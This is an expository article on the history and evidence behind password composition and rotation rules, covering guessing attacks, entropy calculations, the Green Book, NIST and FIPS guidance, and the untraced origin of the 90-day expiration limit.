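# Password composition and rotation rules: how an untested standard spread, why it was reversed late, and what it suggests about prescribing AI alignment training

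## How passwords are attacked and what the rules required

Password rules govern which passwords an organization's users may choose and how long they may keep them. For decades many organizations, especially universities and government offices, required users to mix character types in every password and to change their passwords every few months.

The University of North Carolina had ordinary password rules, which Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) list in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*. Students, faculty and hospital staff each used a single account for email, payroll and benefits. Its password needed at least eight characters, including a letter, a digit and a symbol from a fixed set. Every three months, users had to switch to a password they had not used in the past year, or the university suspended the account. An employee whose password was `tar!heel1` (the university's sports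 teams are the Tar Heels) could change it to `tar!heel2` and still meet every rule. Zhang and colleagues use this pair to illustrate one of the small edits they searched for in the university's records.

The demand for a letter, a digit and a symbol is a *composition rule*, a requirement that a password contain certain character types. Organizations usually choose from four types, which *Revisiting Password Rules* (Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2016) lists as capitals, lower-case letters, digits and the remaining keyboard symbols. Minimum length is a separate requirement. The three-month limit is a *rotation rule*, also called password expiration, which requires users to change a password after a fixed period, whether or not anyone knows it to be compromised. The dispute over rotation has never been about changing a password that has leaked.

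A *blocklist* is a list of common or leaked passwords that a system refuses to accept, such as the thousand most frequent passwords in a leaked file. North Carolina's published conditions did not include one, so `password1!` would have passed.

### How a system stores and checks a password

A well-run system stores a *hash* of each password instead of the password itself. The hash is a scrambled form produced by a one-way function, which nobody can directly reverse. At login, the system runs whatever the user typed through the same function and compares the result with the stored hash.

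The same input always gives the same hash, so two employees who both chose `password1!` would have identical entries in the file, and a thief could look the entry up in a table computed in advance. To prevent this, the system generates a *salt*, a random value for each account, mixes it into the password before hashing, and stores it next to the hash. Even an attacker who knows the salts has to repeat the work for every account. Under NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the current password rules of the US government's standards agency, systems must also use a hashing scheme with an adjustable amount of computation per guess, and should increase that amount as computers get faster.

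In practice, services often store passwords less securely than this. The University of North Carolina gave Zhang and colleagues 51,141 password hashes from closed accounts, and none were salted. Zhang-Kennedy and colleagues note that many services store passwords in readable or recoverable form.

A login system can limit guessing by counting failed attempts and then slowing its responses or locking the account. NIST allows at most 100 consecutive failures. Cheswick, in *Rethinking Passwords* (2012), points to bank cards as proof that a low limit works. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, yet banks have relied on it for some four decades, because the user loses the card or is locked out after a few wrong tries. The drawback is that anyone can lock out somebody else by deliberately typing wrong passwords. In a survey that Zhang-Kennedy and colleagues cite, few sites stopped a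 guesser even after 100 failed logins.

### How hard a password is to guess

*Entropy* measures, in bits, how uncertain a password's value is; each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities. A coin toss has one bit and a random four-digit PIN has about 13. A password of L characters, each chosen at random from a set of C characters, has an entropy of L × log₂ C. Six random lower-case letters give 6 × 4.7, or about 28 bits, which is about 309 million possibilities. Eight random characters from the whole keyboard give about 52 bits, or roughly 20 million times as many possibilities.

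The formula holds only when every possibility is equally likely, and people do not choose that way. Zhang-Kennedy and colleagues compare `wduopv`, six random letters that satisfy a 28-bit policy, with `Pa$$w0rd`, which satisfies a 52-bit policy. On paper the 52-bit policy should produce far stronger passwords. In practice `Pa$$w0rd` is a dictionary word with the usual substitutions, and attackers try those early. (NIST's 2004 guideline nonetheless estimated the strength of user-chosen passwords in bits, and many organizations built policies on the estimate.)

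The *guess number* of a password is how many guesses a given cracking method needs to reach it. This measure doesn't assume that the password is random, but it means little unless the method is known. A program that tries all six-letter combinations in alphabetical order reaches `wduopv` after about 263 million guesses and never reaches `Pa$$w0rd`. A program that takes common words and swaps letters for look-alike symbols finds `Pa$$w0rd` quickly but never finds `wduopv`.

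### The attacks, one by one

*Online guessing* is trying passwords at the login page, where the system can limit the number of attempts. It requires only a valid username, and a sensible attacker starts with the most popular passwords. A composition rule could help by barring `password` and `123456`, but how much it helps depends on what people choose instead. NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, an appendix to the current guideline, says that someone who wanted `password` is likely to choose `Password1`, or `Password1!` if the system also requires a symbol. Attackers know people do this. A blocklist addresses the same weakness more directly because it can reject `Password1!` itself. Rotation helps little, because a new password of the same sort is nearly as likely to be among the next guesses as the old one was, unless the attacker has already tried much of the list.

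*Offline guessing* is testing guesses against a stolen file of hashed passwords, limited only by the attacker's computing power. The attacker takes the salt from the file, hashes a guess with it and looks for a match. There is no lockout, and NIST puts current capacity at many billions of hashes per second. The gap between the two kinds of guessing is enormous. *Pushing on String*, an article written for system administrators, has rough figures for it: an online attacker might manage a million guesses per account at most, while a credible offline attacker will make at least 100 trillion (10¹⁴). The offline figure assumes 1,000 graphics processors, each making a billion guesses per second, at work for four months on a million accounts. (Those assumptions actually multiply out to about 10¹³. The argument survives the difference.)

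A composition rule therefore protects against offline guessing only if it lifts a password past the upper threshold. Strengthening a password to withstand ten billion guesses instead of ten million gives the site no added protection, because the password was already safe from online guessing and can still be cracked offline. *Pushing on String* concedes that its model leaves out the benefit to users who have the same password elsewhere, who still gain if it takes longer to crack.

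Offline guessing also matters only when someone has stolen the password file and the site had hashed and salted it properly, since otherwise the thief has easier methods. Florencio, Herley and van Oorschot, in *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research*, found that both conditions held in only a minority of the breaches that had recently been reported, although the threat of offline attack was the usual justification for demanding so much effort from users.

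Rotation could help against offline guessing in two ways. If cracking takes longer than the rotation period, the password expires before the attacker has it, which was a reasonable hope when computers were slow. If cracking is quick, the next change at least ends the attacker's access, unless the attacker can work out the new password from the old one, as they quickly could from `tar!heel1`.

*Phishing* means tricking users into typing their passwords into a false login page, and *keystroke logging* means using malicious software on their machines to record what they type. Complexity protects against neither. As NIST acknowledges, the attacker receives 40 random characters as easily as `Pa$$w0rd`. The case for rotation is stronger, and its defenders have mostly had captured passwords in mind. Zhang and colleagues quote one who argued that frequent changes shorten the time an attacker can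 use an account before having to take further steps, but who conceded that they do nothing against an attacker who means to do all the damage at once. A keystroke logger that is still on the machine will also record the new password.

The last attack exploits *reuse*. Attackers take usernames and passwords leaked from one site and try them at others, which is called credential stuffing. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft Says Password Strength Doesn't Matter* reports an analysis by Alex Weinert of Microsoft, who wrote that 62% of users admit to reusing passwords. The article illustrates the attack with `L10nK1Ng333`, whose capitals, lower-case letters and digits don't help once the password is in the attacker's list. Some researchers have suggested that differing composition rules make it harder to reuse a password across sites, though Zhang-Kennedy and colleagues found little evidence that this was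 ever the rules' main purpose. A rotation rule could make the leaked password out of date, if the user changes it before the attacker tries it and changes more than the final digit.

The table sets the rules against the attacks on the generous assumption that users respond as the rule-makers hoped.

| Attack | Composition rule | Rotation rule | Blocklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online guessing | Helps if users move away from the most common passwords | Hardly helps | Helps directly |
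| Offline guessing | Helps only if passwords become strong enough to outlast the attacker's computers | Helps if cracking outlasts the period; otherwise ends access at the next change | Helps little, since an adequate list would be impractically long |
| Phishing | No help | Ends access at the next change, if the attacker has not finished by then | No help |
| Keystroke logging | No help | Ends access at the next change, but only once the logger is gone | No help |
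| Reuse of leaked passwords | No direct help | Helps if the change comes before the attacker's attempt | Helps if the leak is already on the list |

Zhang-Kennedy and colleagues drew up their own table, based on published research rather than expected benefits, and gave rotation a lower rating. They rated its value against captured passwords "minimal to none" and its effect on guessing as minimal. They rated strength rules (length, composition and blocklists together) more favorably, crediting them with reducing online guessing where the site also locks accounts.

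### NIST and the force of its wording

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, publishes numbered Special Publications (SPs) on computer security. SP 800-63 is its guideline on electronic authentication, and part B has covered passwords since 2017. Circular A-130, an instruction from the White House budget office, requires federal agencies to apply NIST's security guidelines. SP 800-63 does not cover national security systems.

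The guideline doesn't bind anyone else in the United States by default. NIST (2025) offers it to nongovernmental organizations for voluntary use and says that companies and state, local and tribal governments "may consider" it where appropriate. Many of them copy it anyway. Zhang-Kennedy and colleagues say that companies often choose password rules to match standard security policies and audit guidelines, whether or not the rules suit the service. Cheswick's blunter explanation is that doing the same as everybody else makes an effective legal defence.

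In these documents, SHALL marks a requirement, and an organization that departs from it cannot claim to conform. SHOULD marks a recommendation, which an organization can decline and still conform. Under the current text, a system SHALL require at least 15 characters where the password is the only proof of identity, and SHOULD permit a maximum length of at least 64. A site that limits passwords to 40 characters can therefore still conform, but one that accepts ten-character passwords as the only proof of identity cannot. NIST gives its reasons for the password rules in an appendix marked "informative", which means the appendix is not binding.

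Cheswick traces most of the rules to a 1985 Defense Department guideline, not to NIST. NIST became involved in 2004 with the first SP 800-63, which gave guidance on estimating how much strength such rules add to a password. In July 2025 NIST released the fourth revision, which prohibits both composition and rotation rules.

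## The calculations the rules were built on

The Defense Department's 1985 guideline and NIST's 2004 guideline both used calculations to set password strength, because their writers had very little data on the passwords people choose. The best evidence available in 1985 was *Password Security* (Morris and Thompson, 1979), a Bell Laboratories study of 3,289 passwords collected from many users over a long period. *Passwords Security* (Zviran and Haga, 1990) reported that nobody had followed up that study.

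### What people chose without rules

No rule constrained the users in the Bell Laboratories collection, and most of them chose short strings or ordinary words.

| Kind of password | Number |
|---|---|
| One character | 15 |
| Two characters | 72 |
| Three characters | 464 |
| Four letters or digits | 477 |
| Five letters, all capitals or all lower-case | 706 |
| Six lower-case letters | 605 |
| Others found in dictionaries, name lists and the like | 492 |
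| Total easily found | 2,831 (86%) |

On a PDP-11/70, a minicomputer of the time, a program took 1.25 milliseconds to encrypt a guess and compare it with the password file. Morris and Thompson calculated that at that speed an attacker could try every string of six lower-case letters in 107 hours, and every string of six printable characters in 29 years.

That jump, with no added length, is the mathematical argument for composition rules. The argument assumes that users draw evenly on the larger character set. A 250,000-word dictionary took only five minutes to test, and a dictionary search alone recovered about a third of the collection. In 1979 Morris and Thompson also published a list of variations worth an attacker's time, including first names, licence plates, words spelled backwards and words with a capital first letter, which is the easiest way to satisfy a capital-letter rule.

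They also described an installation where the system assigned each user a password of eight random-looking letters and digits. Searching every such string would have taken 112 years. But the generator had a limited number of starting values and could produce only that many passwords. A friendly attacker generated them all and had every password on the system after about a minute of machine time. The 112-year figure was correct for a search of every string, but it overstated the passwords' security because most of those strings could never occur. The 52-bit rating of `Pa$$w0rd` is based on the same mistake.

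Morris and Thompson's remedies relied mostly on the computer, not on users. They switched to a much slower encryption method and added a salt, which multiplied the work of testing a guess against a large password file by 4,096. The only change for users was a prompt that asked for a longer password if they typed fewer than six letters, all in one case, or fewer than five characters from a larger character set. The prompt favored variety, as composition rules later did, but a user could still choose a spouse's name. Morris and Thompson did not suggest that users change their passwords regularly.

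### The Green Book formula

Brand and Makey (1985), in *Department of Defense Password Management Guideline*, treated password strength as a problem in probability. They wrote the guideline, usually called the Green Book, for military systems that handled classified or other sensitive information. It is the document to which Cheswick traced most of the later rules. Its central formula is

P = L × R / S

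where P is the chance that an attacker guesses a password during its lifetime L, R is the number of guesses per unit of time, and S is the number of possible passwords. Over the lifetime the attacker makes L × R different guesses. If every password is equally likely, the chance that the right one is among them is simply the share of the possibilities that the attacker has tried. With five possible passwords and three guesses, it is three in five.

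To set a password length, an administrator picks an acceptable P, calculates the S it requires, and finds how many characters give that many possible passwords. Brand and Makey took their example from a real network. Over a slow telephone connection, an attacker could make about 8.5 guesses a minute, or 12,240 a day. They set P at one in a million, a value they called arbitrary. In a six-month lifetime of 183 days, the attacker makes about 2.24 million guesses, so the system needs about 2.24 trillion possible passwords. Dividing the logarithm of that number by the logarithm of 26 gives 8.72 letters, which rounds up to nine. A 12-month lifetime doubles the number of guesses and gives 8.94 letters, which also rounds up to nine.

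So halving the lifetime saved nothing. Each extra letter multiplies the possibilities by 26, whereas doubling the lifetime only doubles the guesses. One more letter would make up for a lifetime 26 times as long, which is the difference between changing a password every two weeks and changing it once a year. Brand and Makey themselves remarked that lifetime was "not the critical factor" in the example, provided that users changed the password at least once a year. (For passwords of letters and digits they got 7.93 and 8.13 characters, and used eight for both. Rounding 8.13 down lets the risk rise to about 1.6 in a million, which evidently didn't trouble them.)

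Brand and Makey recommended a maximum password lifetime of one year, and less where there were known threats, because the longer a password is in use, the more opportunities there are to expose it. Defenders of rotation still make this argument about captured passwords. But Brand and Makey's formula has no term for the rate at which passwords leak, and they cited no data on that rate, so the one-year limit was a judgement rather than a result of the calculation. For very sensitive systems, they also described expiring a password after a number of failed login attempts, such as 100, instead of after a fixed time. That fits the formula better, since the number of guesses determines the risk.

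The formula also holds only if all passwords are equally likely. Brand and Makey therefore wanted a machine to generate every password, since so many user-created ones were easy to guess. They specified that the generator should have at least as many starting values as the number of passwords required, which would have prevented the one-minute search that Morris and Thompson described. To help users remember their passwords, they proposed pronounceable strings, or three words drawn at random from a list of about 23,300. Composition rules were unnecessary because users would not choose their own passwords.

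In practice even the military let people make up their own passwords, as the Naval Postgraduate School did for its mainframe. Zviran and Haga surveyed students and staff there. Of the 860 respondents who used passwords, 80% had one made only of letters, 78% had based it on something personally meaningful, and 79.5% never changed it. Nobody knew what S was for passwords like these. No single value would have worked anyway, because some passwords are far more popular than others.

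### NIST's points for characters

Burr, Dodson and Polk (2006), in *Electronic Authentication Guideline*, tried to put a number on the user-chosen passwords that Brand and Makey had wanted to abolish. This is the updated text of the first SP 800-63, which NIST issued in June 2004, and its list of corrections shows no change to the appendix on password strength. (William Burr later said that he regretted much of his password advice.)

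Federal policy distinguished four levels of assurance for online services, and a password alone could be enough for the lower two. At Level 1, an online attacker who knew only the username had to have at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing the password during its lifetime. At Level 2, the limit was 1 in 16,384. To apply these limits, an agency needed to estimate how hard its users' passwords were to guess.

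Burr and colleagues based their estimate on an experiment that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published in 1951. Shannon gave people strings of English text and asked them to guess the next character. The first character was hard to guess, at 4.6 to 4.7 bits of entropy, and later ones were easier, falling to about 1.5 bits after eight characters. Burr and colleagues used these results to make a scoring scheme for passwords.

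| Feature | Bits |
|---|---|
| First character | 4 |
| Second to eighth characters | 2 each |
| Ninth to twentieth characters | 1.5 each |
| Later characters | 1 each |
| Composition rule requiring capitals and non-alphabetic characters | 6 |
| Check against a dictionary of at least 50,000 common passwords | Up to 6, falling to 0 at 20 characters |

An eight-character password therefore scores 4 + (7 × 2) = 18 bits, or 30 bits if the system imposes both a composition rule and a dictionary check. Eight random keyboard characters have about 52 bits. The scheme already allowed for human-chosen passwords being millions of times easier to guess than random ones, so it is unfair to say that NIST confused the two.

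An agency could have required longer passwords instead of symbols. Four extra characters at 1.5 bits each add 6 bits, the same as the composition rule, so a 12-character password with no rules and an eight-character one under a composition rule both score 24 bits. With a dictionary check, replacing the composition rule takes a few more extra characters, because the bonus for the check shrinks as passwords get longer. Reaching 30 bits then takes 14 characters without a composition rule and eight with one. Burr and colleagues also suggested that a system might score each password and accept any that reached a minimum, such as 24 bits. Their example of a good long password was `IamtheCapitanofthePina4`, which scored 45 bits.

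The figure for composition rules is the weakest part of the scheme. Shannon's subjects worked with 26 letters and a space, so his experiment provides no evidence about capitals, digits or symbols. Burr and colleagues assigned the 6 bits without deriving them. They reasoned that the benefit was "probably modest" and roughly the same at any password length, although 6 bits means 64 times as many guesses.

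NIST's 2004 *Electronic Authentication Guideline* acknowledged that NIST had little data on the passwords people choose under particular rules, and that administrators who did have data were understandably reluctant to share it. It called the similarity between passwords and English text "a big assumption" and told readers to treat the scheme as no more than a "very rough rule of thumb". It also predicted that users would respond to a composition rule by putting a capital at the start, adding punctuation at the end, or replacing `s` with `$`. It expected rules that forced passwords to look highly random to be counterproductive, because people would write the passwords down and stick them on their monitors. Much of the later criticism of composition rules appears in this discussion, a few paragraphs before the table that rewards such rules.

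The numbers travelled more easily than the warnings. In August 2005 Route Fifty's *How strong is your password?* gave government IT readers the bits per character as NIST's "formulas", without the cautions about data. (Weir and colleagues later tested the scheme on leaked passwords and found it a poor guide to how quickly they fell.)

### The lifetimes in NIST's examples

In the first version of the guideline, from 2004, the password requirements for Level 1 did not stipulate a lifetime for credentials. Those for Level 2 limited the chance of a successful guess "over the life of the password" and left each agency to decide how long that life should be. Specific lifetimes appear only in two worked examples in the appendix. The requirements therefore don't support the popular account that the 2004 guideline told organizations to change passwords every 90 days. Nor do they support the milder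 claim in *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (2024) that every version before 2017 recommended regular expiration.

In one example, the system issues random six-character passwords, which have 39.5 bits of entropy, and locks the account for a minute after three failed attempts. The Level 2 limit allows about 45 million failed attempts, which would take an attacker roughly 30 years at three a minute. The published text gives 90 years, apparently by mistake. Users in this example change their passwords every ten years, whereas in a January 2004 draft they changed them every five.

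The other example assumes users choose eight-character passwords under a composition rule and a dictionary check, which gives an estimate of 30 bits. Dividing 2³⁰ by 2¹⁴ gives 2¹⁶, or 65,536 permitted failures. In both the draft and the final text, the system locks the account for a day after six failures, and users change their passwords every two years. An attacker therefore gets 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 attempts at each password. At that rate, reaching 65,536 failures would take about 30 years, so even the two-year lifetime was far shorter than NIST's own arithmetic required. A 90-day limit would have been about one-eighth as long as the two-year one.

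### Why entropy does not measure resistance to guessing

The step from 30 bits to 65,536 permitted failures contains an error that has nothing to do with the quality of Shannon's data. It treats a 30-bit password as one of 2³⁰ equally likely possibilities. Shannon entropy is an average over all passwords, in which each one counts in proportion to its probability p:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Two sets of passwords can have the same average and offer an attacker completely different prospects.

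Two different password systems can have the same entropy. In system A, a computer gives each user one of 2²⁰ passwords (about a million) at random, so the entropy is 20 bits. In system B, half the users choose `Password1!`, and a computer gives each of the others one of 2³⁸ passwords (about 275 billion) at random. `Password1!` has a probability of 1/2, which corresponds to 1 bit, and each of the other passwords has a probability of 1 in 2³⁹, which corresponds to 39 bits. Each group makes up half the users, so the entropy of system B is (½ × 1) + (½ × 39) = 20 bits.

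| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| Chance that the first guess succeeds | About 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2 |
| Chance of success within 100 guesses | About 1 in 10,000 | Just over 1 in 2 |
| Average number of guesses needed | About 500,000 | About 69 billion |

An online attacker has almost no chance of guessing a given user's password in system A, but can get into half the accounts in system B with the first guess. System A is weaker if the attacker has a stolen password file, because 2²⁰ guesses recover every password in system A and only about half of those in system B. The average number of guesses is no better a guide than entropy, because the rare passwords in system B raise its average to 69 billion even though the first guess works for half the users.

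A more useful measure is the share of accounts an attacker captures with a given number of guesses, starting with the most popular passwords. *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets* (2021) defines resistance to guessing as the combined probability of the G most common passwords, and recommends this measure for decisions such as how many failed logins to permit. But calculating it requires data on which passwords people use and how often, which Burr and colleagues did not have.

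NIST SP 800-63 did address part of the problem. It distinguished guessing entropy, the average work of guessing one user's password, from *min-entropy*, which depends only on the most common password. It also described how an attacker could exploit low min-entropy. If one user in 1,000 has one of the two most popular passwords, an attacker who tries both on 700 accounts has about an even chance of getting into at least one. To guard against this, it required 10 bits of min-entropy at Level 2, which the dictionary check was expected to provide.

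A system could pass both of NIST's strength calculations and still fail the requirement they were meant to satisfy, because ten bits permits a password that one user in 1,024 has chosen. An attacker who tries that password on a given account has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success with a single guess. That is already 16 times the Level 2 maximum of 1 in 16,384, and the calculation allowed 65,536 guesses.

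### What rotation adds against guessing

In 2015 Chiasson and van Oorschot, in *Quantifying the security advantage of password expiration policies*, calculated how much rotation could help against guessing if users behaved ideally and chose every new password at random. Suppose an attacker can search the whole space of possible passwords in one year. If the password never changes, the attacker is certain to find it within the year. If the user changes it every three months, the attacker gets through a quarter of the possibilities each time and then has to start again. Each password has a 3/4 chance of not being found while it is in use, so the chance that the attacker finds none of the four is (3/4)⁴. The attacker's chance of success over the year falls from 100% to 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 68%.

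More frequent changes achieve very little beyond that. Monthly changes bring the figure to about 65%. If an organization made everyone choose a new random password every day, this attacker would still break into just over 63% of accounts. With n changes a year, the figure is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which falls toward 1 − 1/e, about 63%, as n grows.

A search time of one year is also the case in which quarterly changes help most. An attacker who could cover only 1% of the space in a year has a 1% chance of success without rotation and a 0.996% chance with it. An attacker who could cover the whole space in three months succeeds under either policy. Lengthening the password helps much more, since one extra random lower-case letter would cut the one-year attacker's chance from 100% to about 4% without any password changes.

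The Green Book formula is easy to misread because P is the risk for each password, not the risk over a year. Cutting L from a year to six months halves P, but the user then goes through two passwords a year. At a risk of one in a million, the chance that an attacker guesses one of them during the year is practically unchanged.

Rotation can help the attacker when users choose their own passwords. Suppose that everyone in system B chose a password independently each quarter, with the same even odds of picking `Password1!`. An attacker who tried that password after each change would have a 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%, chance of getting into a given account during the year, compared with about 50% if nobody ever changed passwords. The 94% is only an illustration, because people's new passwords tend to resemble their old ones. Measuring how much that resemblance helps an attacker who has the old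 password requires data.

### What calculation can and cannot settle

These calculations are sound where their assumptions hold. A designer who issues random passwords and limits the rate of guessing can calculate the length required, as Brand and Makey did. Chiasson and van Oorschot's result is strong evidence against rotation as a defence against guessing, because they assumed ideal users and still found little benefit. Their result does not apply to passwords that an attacker has already captured.

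Calculation doesn't settle even whether composition rules help or harm. *Skeptic* (2020), a study of how to select composition policies, gives an example in which half the users choose the most popular password, a quarter choose the next, an eighth the one after that, and so on. A policy then bans the top two. If everyone affected moves to the most popular password still allowed, an attacker's best single guess succeeds seven-eighths of the time, up from half. If they spread themselves over the permitted passwords in proportion to existing popularity, the best guess still succeeds half the time. If they scatter across passwords that hardly anyone else uses, it succeeds only about an eighth of the time. The same rule can produce any of these outcomes, so neither NIST's 6-bit bonus nor the later claim that composition rules made every password weaker follows from the mathematics.

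The strongest argument for rotation is that it limits the harm from passwords that attackers have without anyone knowing. That argument needs a different kind of evidence, namely how often attackers capture passwords, how soon they use them and how much they can still do before the next change. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Paper* (2012) pointed out that there were still no data on compromise rates at organizations with different password-change policies, 27 years after Brand and Makey recommended a limit of one year.

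## How the rules spread from guidance to audit requirement

The one-year limit that Brand and Makey recommended for military systems became compulsory in a civilian standard, *Password Usage* (1985), usually called FIPS 112. The National Bureau of Standards (renamed NIST in 1988) issued the standard, which applied to every federal department and agency that used passwords. FIPS 112 required far less of users than later rules did.

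### A federal standard that accepted four digits

FIPS 112 had a "composition" requirement, but the word meant the set of characters a system accepts, not types of character, such as symbols, that every password must contain. The set needed at least ten characters and a password at least four, so a four-digit bank-card PIN met the standard. The Bureau allowed digits alone because organizations with numeric keypads wanted to use the standard too. In its accompanying guidelines, the Bureau preferred the full set of 95 keyboard characters and discouraged passwords made only of letters, since people limited to letters tend to choose names, nicknames and home towns.

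Passwords had to expire within a year, and agencies were supposed to choose the shortest practical lifetime below that. But the Bureau said passwords should change often "only if the cost of replacement is reasonable" and the owner can easily adopt the new one. Its main argument, the familiar one about captured passwords, holds only if the new password is "totally independent" of the old one. Changing `tar!heel1` to `tar!heel2` doesn't meet that condition.

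The Bureau developed its criteria through consultation. In 1980 it circulated a draft with five levels of security, but workshop participants said the levels were unworkable. The Bureau replaced them with a single set of minimum criteria, moved the advice on higher security to an appendix, and revised both after public comments in 1981. In its account of this process, the Bureau mentions no study of how users respond to password rules.

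The appendix described three example systems. The low-security system used passwords of four to six digits that lasted a year. The medium-security system used passwords of letters and digits that lasted six months. The high-security system generated its own passwords from the whole keyboard and replaced them every month.

Each agency's security officer had to write down a rationale for every setting. The Bureau supplied a sample for an imaginary Department of Secrecy, in which the entire rationale for a six-month password lifetime is "Analyzed sensitivity of the data." An official could evidently meet the requirement without having an actual reason for the setting. Being strict was also much easier than being lenient, because an agency could exceed the standard on the basis of its own risk analysis but needed a waiver from the Secretary of Commerce to fall below it.

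### The auditors' version

Three years later, *Auditing Password Usage* (Branstad and Gallegos, 1988) turned the standard into a guide for auditors of computer systems. Dennis Branstad managed a computer security group at the Bureau, and Frederick Gallegos worked for the General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress. They reprinted the three example systems to show "what auditors should look for", but warned that these were not the only suitable combinations of settings and that meeting the standard would not satisfy every security requirement.

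So the general caveats survived this step, but some of the detail was lost. The condition about reasonable cost became one entry in a list of things that affect a password's useful life. The one-year maximum appeared only as a setting in the low-security example, while the medium and high examples used six months and one month. An auditor could easily conclude from this that shorter lifetimes mean better security. Branstad and Gallegos also wrote that the "minimum composition of a password is 10 characters". In the standard, this referred to the ten digits from which each character could be chosen, but a hurried reader would take it for a minimum length.

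### Windows supplies the numbers

Modern composition rules were well established by the time NIST wrote about them in 2004. *The Strong Password Dilemma* (2002), a chapter from a textbook on authentication, describes how they had accumulated since the 1960s. At first, users only had to remember their passwords and keep them secret. Then new attacks prompted new rules, each with a justification that made sense at the time.

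One route by which such rules reached government offices went through Microsoft. Singer and Anderson (2013), in *Rethinking Password Policies*, tried to find out where NASA's password requirements came from. NASA claimed to follow the Federal Desktop Core Configuration, a set of standard settings for government computers. Singer and Anderson found nothing in the configuration's documents that described or justified the rules. The closest match was Windows NT Service Pack 2, with which Microsoft had introduced a six-character minimum and a requirement to mix character types. (They describe the requirement as one character from each of four types. The complexity setting that Windows administrators know asks for three of the four.)

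Windows 2000 let administrators change the password settings and came with a default password lifetime of 42 days. According to Singer and Anderson, Microsoft advised lifetimes of 30, 60 or 90 days where security was a concern and 120, 150 or 180 where it was less important. Microsoft did not define "less important" or explain how it had chosen the numbers. Its security baselines, the settings it recommends to organizations, once had a 90-day limit and later a 60-day one.

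Singer and Anderson say only that the rules appear to come from Windows, based on resemblance. Their evidence that nobody had justified the numbers is stronger, because they checked the documents where a justification should have appeared and found none. They also found no justification in a 2011 National Security Agency guide that recommended ten characters, all four character types and a change every 60 days.

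### From settings to duties

The Defense Department's version qualifies its rule on password expiration, then drops the qualification in guidance on the same page. The control, republished on the website STIG Viewer, requires passwords of at least eight characters, including a capital, a lower-case letter, a digit and a special character. It also states that systems should enforce automatic expiration "to the extent system capabilities permit". Under the guidance for administrators below it, they must enable expiration, and users must change passwords at least every 90 days on classified and sensitive systems. The guidance gives no reason for choosing 90 days. It cites a document of April 2004, so it can't be older than that.

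The department anticipated one way around the rule and required at least four characters to differ from the previous password, which would have ruled out `tar!heel2`.

Companies that handle payment cards are contractually required to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). From the first version in December 2004 until version 3.2.1 in 2018, it required passwords of at least seven characters with both letters and digits, and a change at least every 90 days. DigiCert's *no more unnecessary password changes for certificate authorities* gives some idea of the standard's influence. It reports that when others proposed dropping the 90-day change, the most common complaints came from companies that also had to comply with PCI DSS. DigiCert sells security certificates and was arguing for dropping the requirement, but this is at least an observation about who objected and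 why.

ISO/IEC 17799:2005, the international code of practice for information security, was less specific. It advised organizations to have users choose memorable passwords that were not all letters or all digits, and change them at regular intervals or after a certain number of uses. It did not say how long the intervals should be, so an organization that wanted to show an auditor it followed this advice had to find a figure somewhere else.

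### A NIST draft with the objections in it

Parts of NIST's 2009 draft *Guide to Enterprise Password Management* read like the later case against the rules. Scarfone and Souppaya (2009) mention requiring three of four character types, but only as an example of a complexity policy. As in the 2004 appendix, they expect users to satisfy such a policy in predictable ways, for example with `Nist2008`. They suggest that favoring length over complexity may help if people have to memorize their passwords.

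Scarfone and Souppaya point out that if an organization cuts password lifetime from 60 days to 30 to stay ahead of someone cracking its stolen hashes, the attacker needs only twice the hardware to make up the difference. In another of their examples, an attacker has a thousand computers, each testing a billion guesses per second. Eight-character passwords drawn from a set of 72 characters last 12 minutes, while 12-character passwords from the same set last more than 500 years. No plausible rotation rule would protect the shorter passwords, and the longer ones don't need one. Scarfone and Souppaya add that people who go from `password07` to `password08` make expiration largely ineffective and may end up with weaker passwords than they would have had without it.

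Scarfone and Souppaya nevertheless left the decision to each organization and set no expiration period. They accepted that expiration limits the damage from some captured passwords. NIST never finished the document and retired the draft in 2016. In it, they thank Bill Burr, among other colleagues, for reviewing it.

### The search for a reason behind 90 days

These are the limits in the documents up to this point, with NIST's 2004 guideline for comparison.

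| Date | Document or product | Character types | Longest lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | FIPS 112 | None required | 1 year; examples of 6 months and 1 month |
| 2000 | Windows 2000 | Optional setting | 42 days by default; 30, 60 or 90 advised |
| 2004 | SP 800-63 | None required, but credit for a rule | None required; examples of 2 and 10 years |
| April 2004 or later | Defense Department guidance | Letters, digits and special characters | 90 days |
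| December 2004 | PCI DSS | Letters and digits | 90 days |
| 2005 | ISO/IEC 17799 | Not all letters or all digits | "Regular intervals" |
| 2009 | Draft SP 800-118 (Scarfone and Souppaya) | Left to the organization | Left to the organization |
| 2011 | National Security Agency guide | All four | 60 days |

The earliest traceable mention of the 90-day interval is in Microsoft's advice for Windows 2000, where it is one of six round numbers, though earlier mentions may well exist. None of the documents that name the figure gives a reason for it, and Singer and Anderson found no risk justification for any of the common intervals, from 42 days to a year.

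Spitzner's *Time for Password Expiration to Die* repeats the most popular later explanation for the 90-day limit, that someone decades ago estimated an average computer would take about 90 days to crack an average password hash. This is hard to believe as stated, because cracking time depends heavily on the length of the password and the speed of the computer. On the machine Morris and Thompson used in 1979, searching all strings of six lower-case letters took 107 hours. Seven letters would have taken 26 times as long, or about 116 days, and a faster computer would have shortened both times.

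*Why Password Rotation is Bad* (2010) gives a possible origin for password expiration. It quotes Gene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, who thought that Defense Department contractors had once done "some back-of-the-envelope calculation" of the time an attacker would need. Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers at University College London, reports that he traced regular changes to military mainframes of the 1970s that were not connected to a network. Such a calculation would fit the reasoning in the Green Book, but Spafford presented this account as the best he could find, and nobody has produced the calculation. Gapinski (2020), in *Possible reason why password usage rules are such a mess*, told a cryptography mailing list that he "did not have much luck" in his own search for the origin of expiration.

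If the purpose was to limit the use of captured passwords, 90 days is a strange choice. Singer and Anderson point out that if a theft is equally likely at any moment, the thief has the password for half the rotation period on average, which is 45 days under a 90-day rule and 21 under Microsoft's 42-day default. None of the documents includes the data on thefts needed to justify choosing one period over the other.

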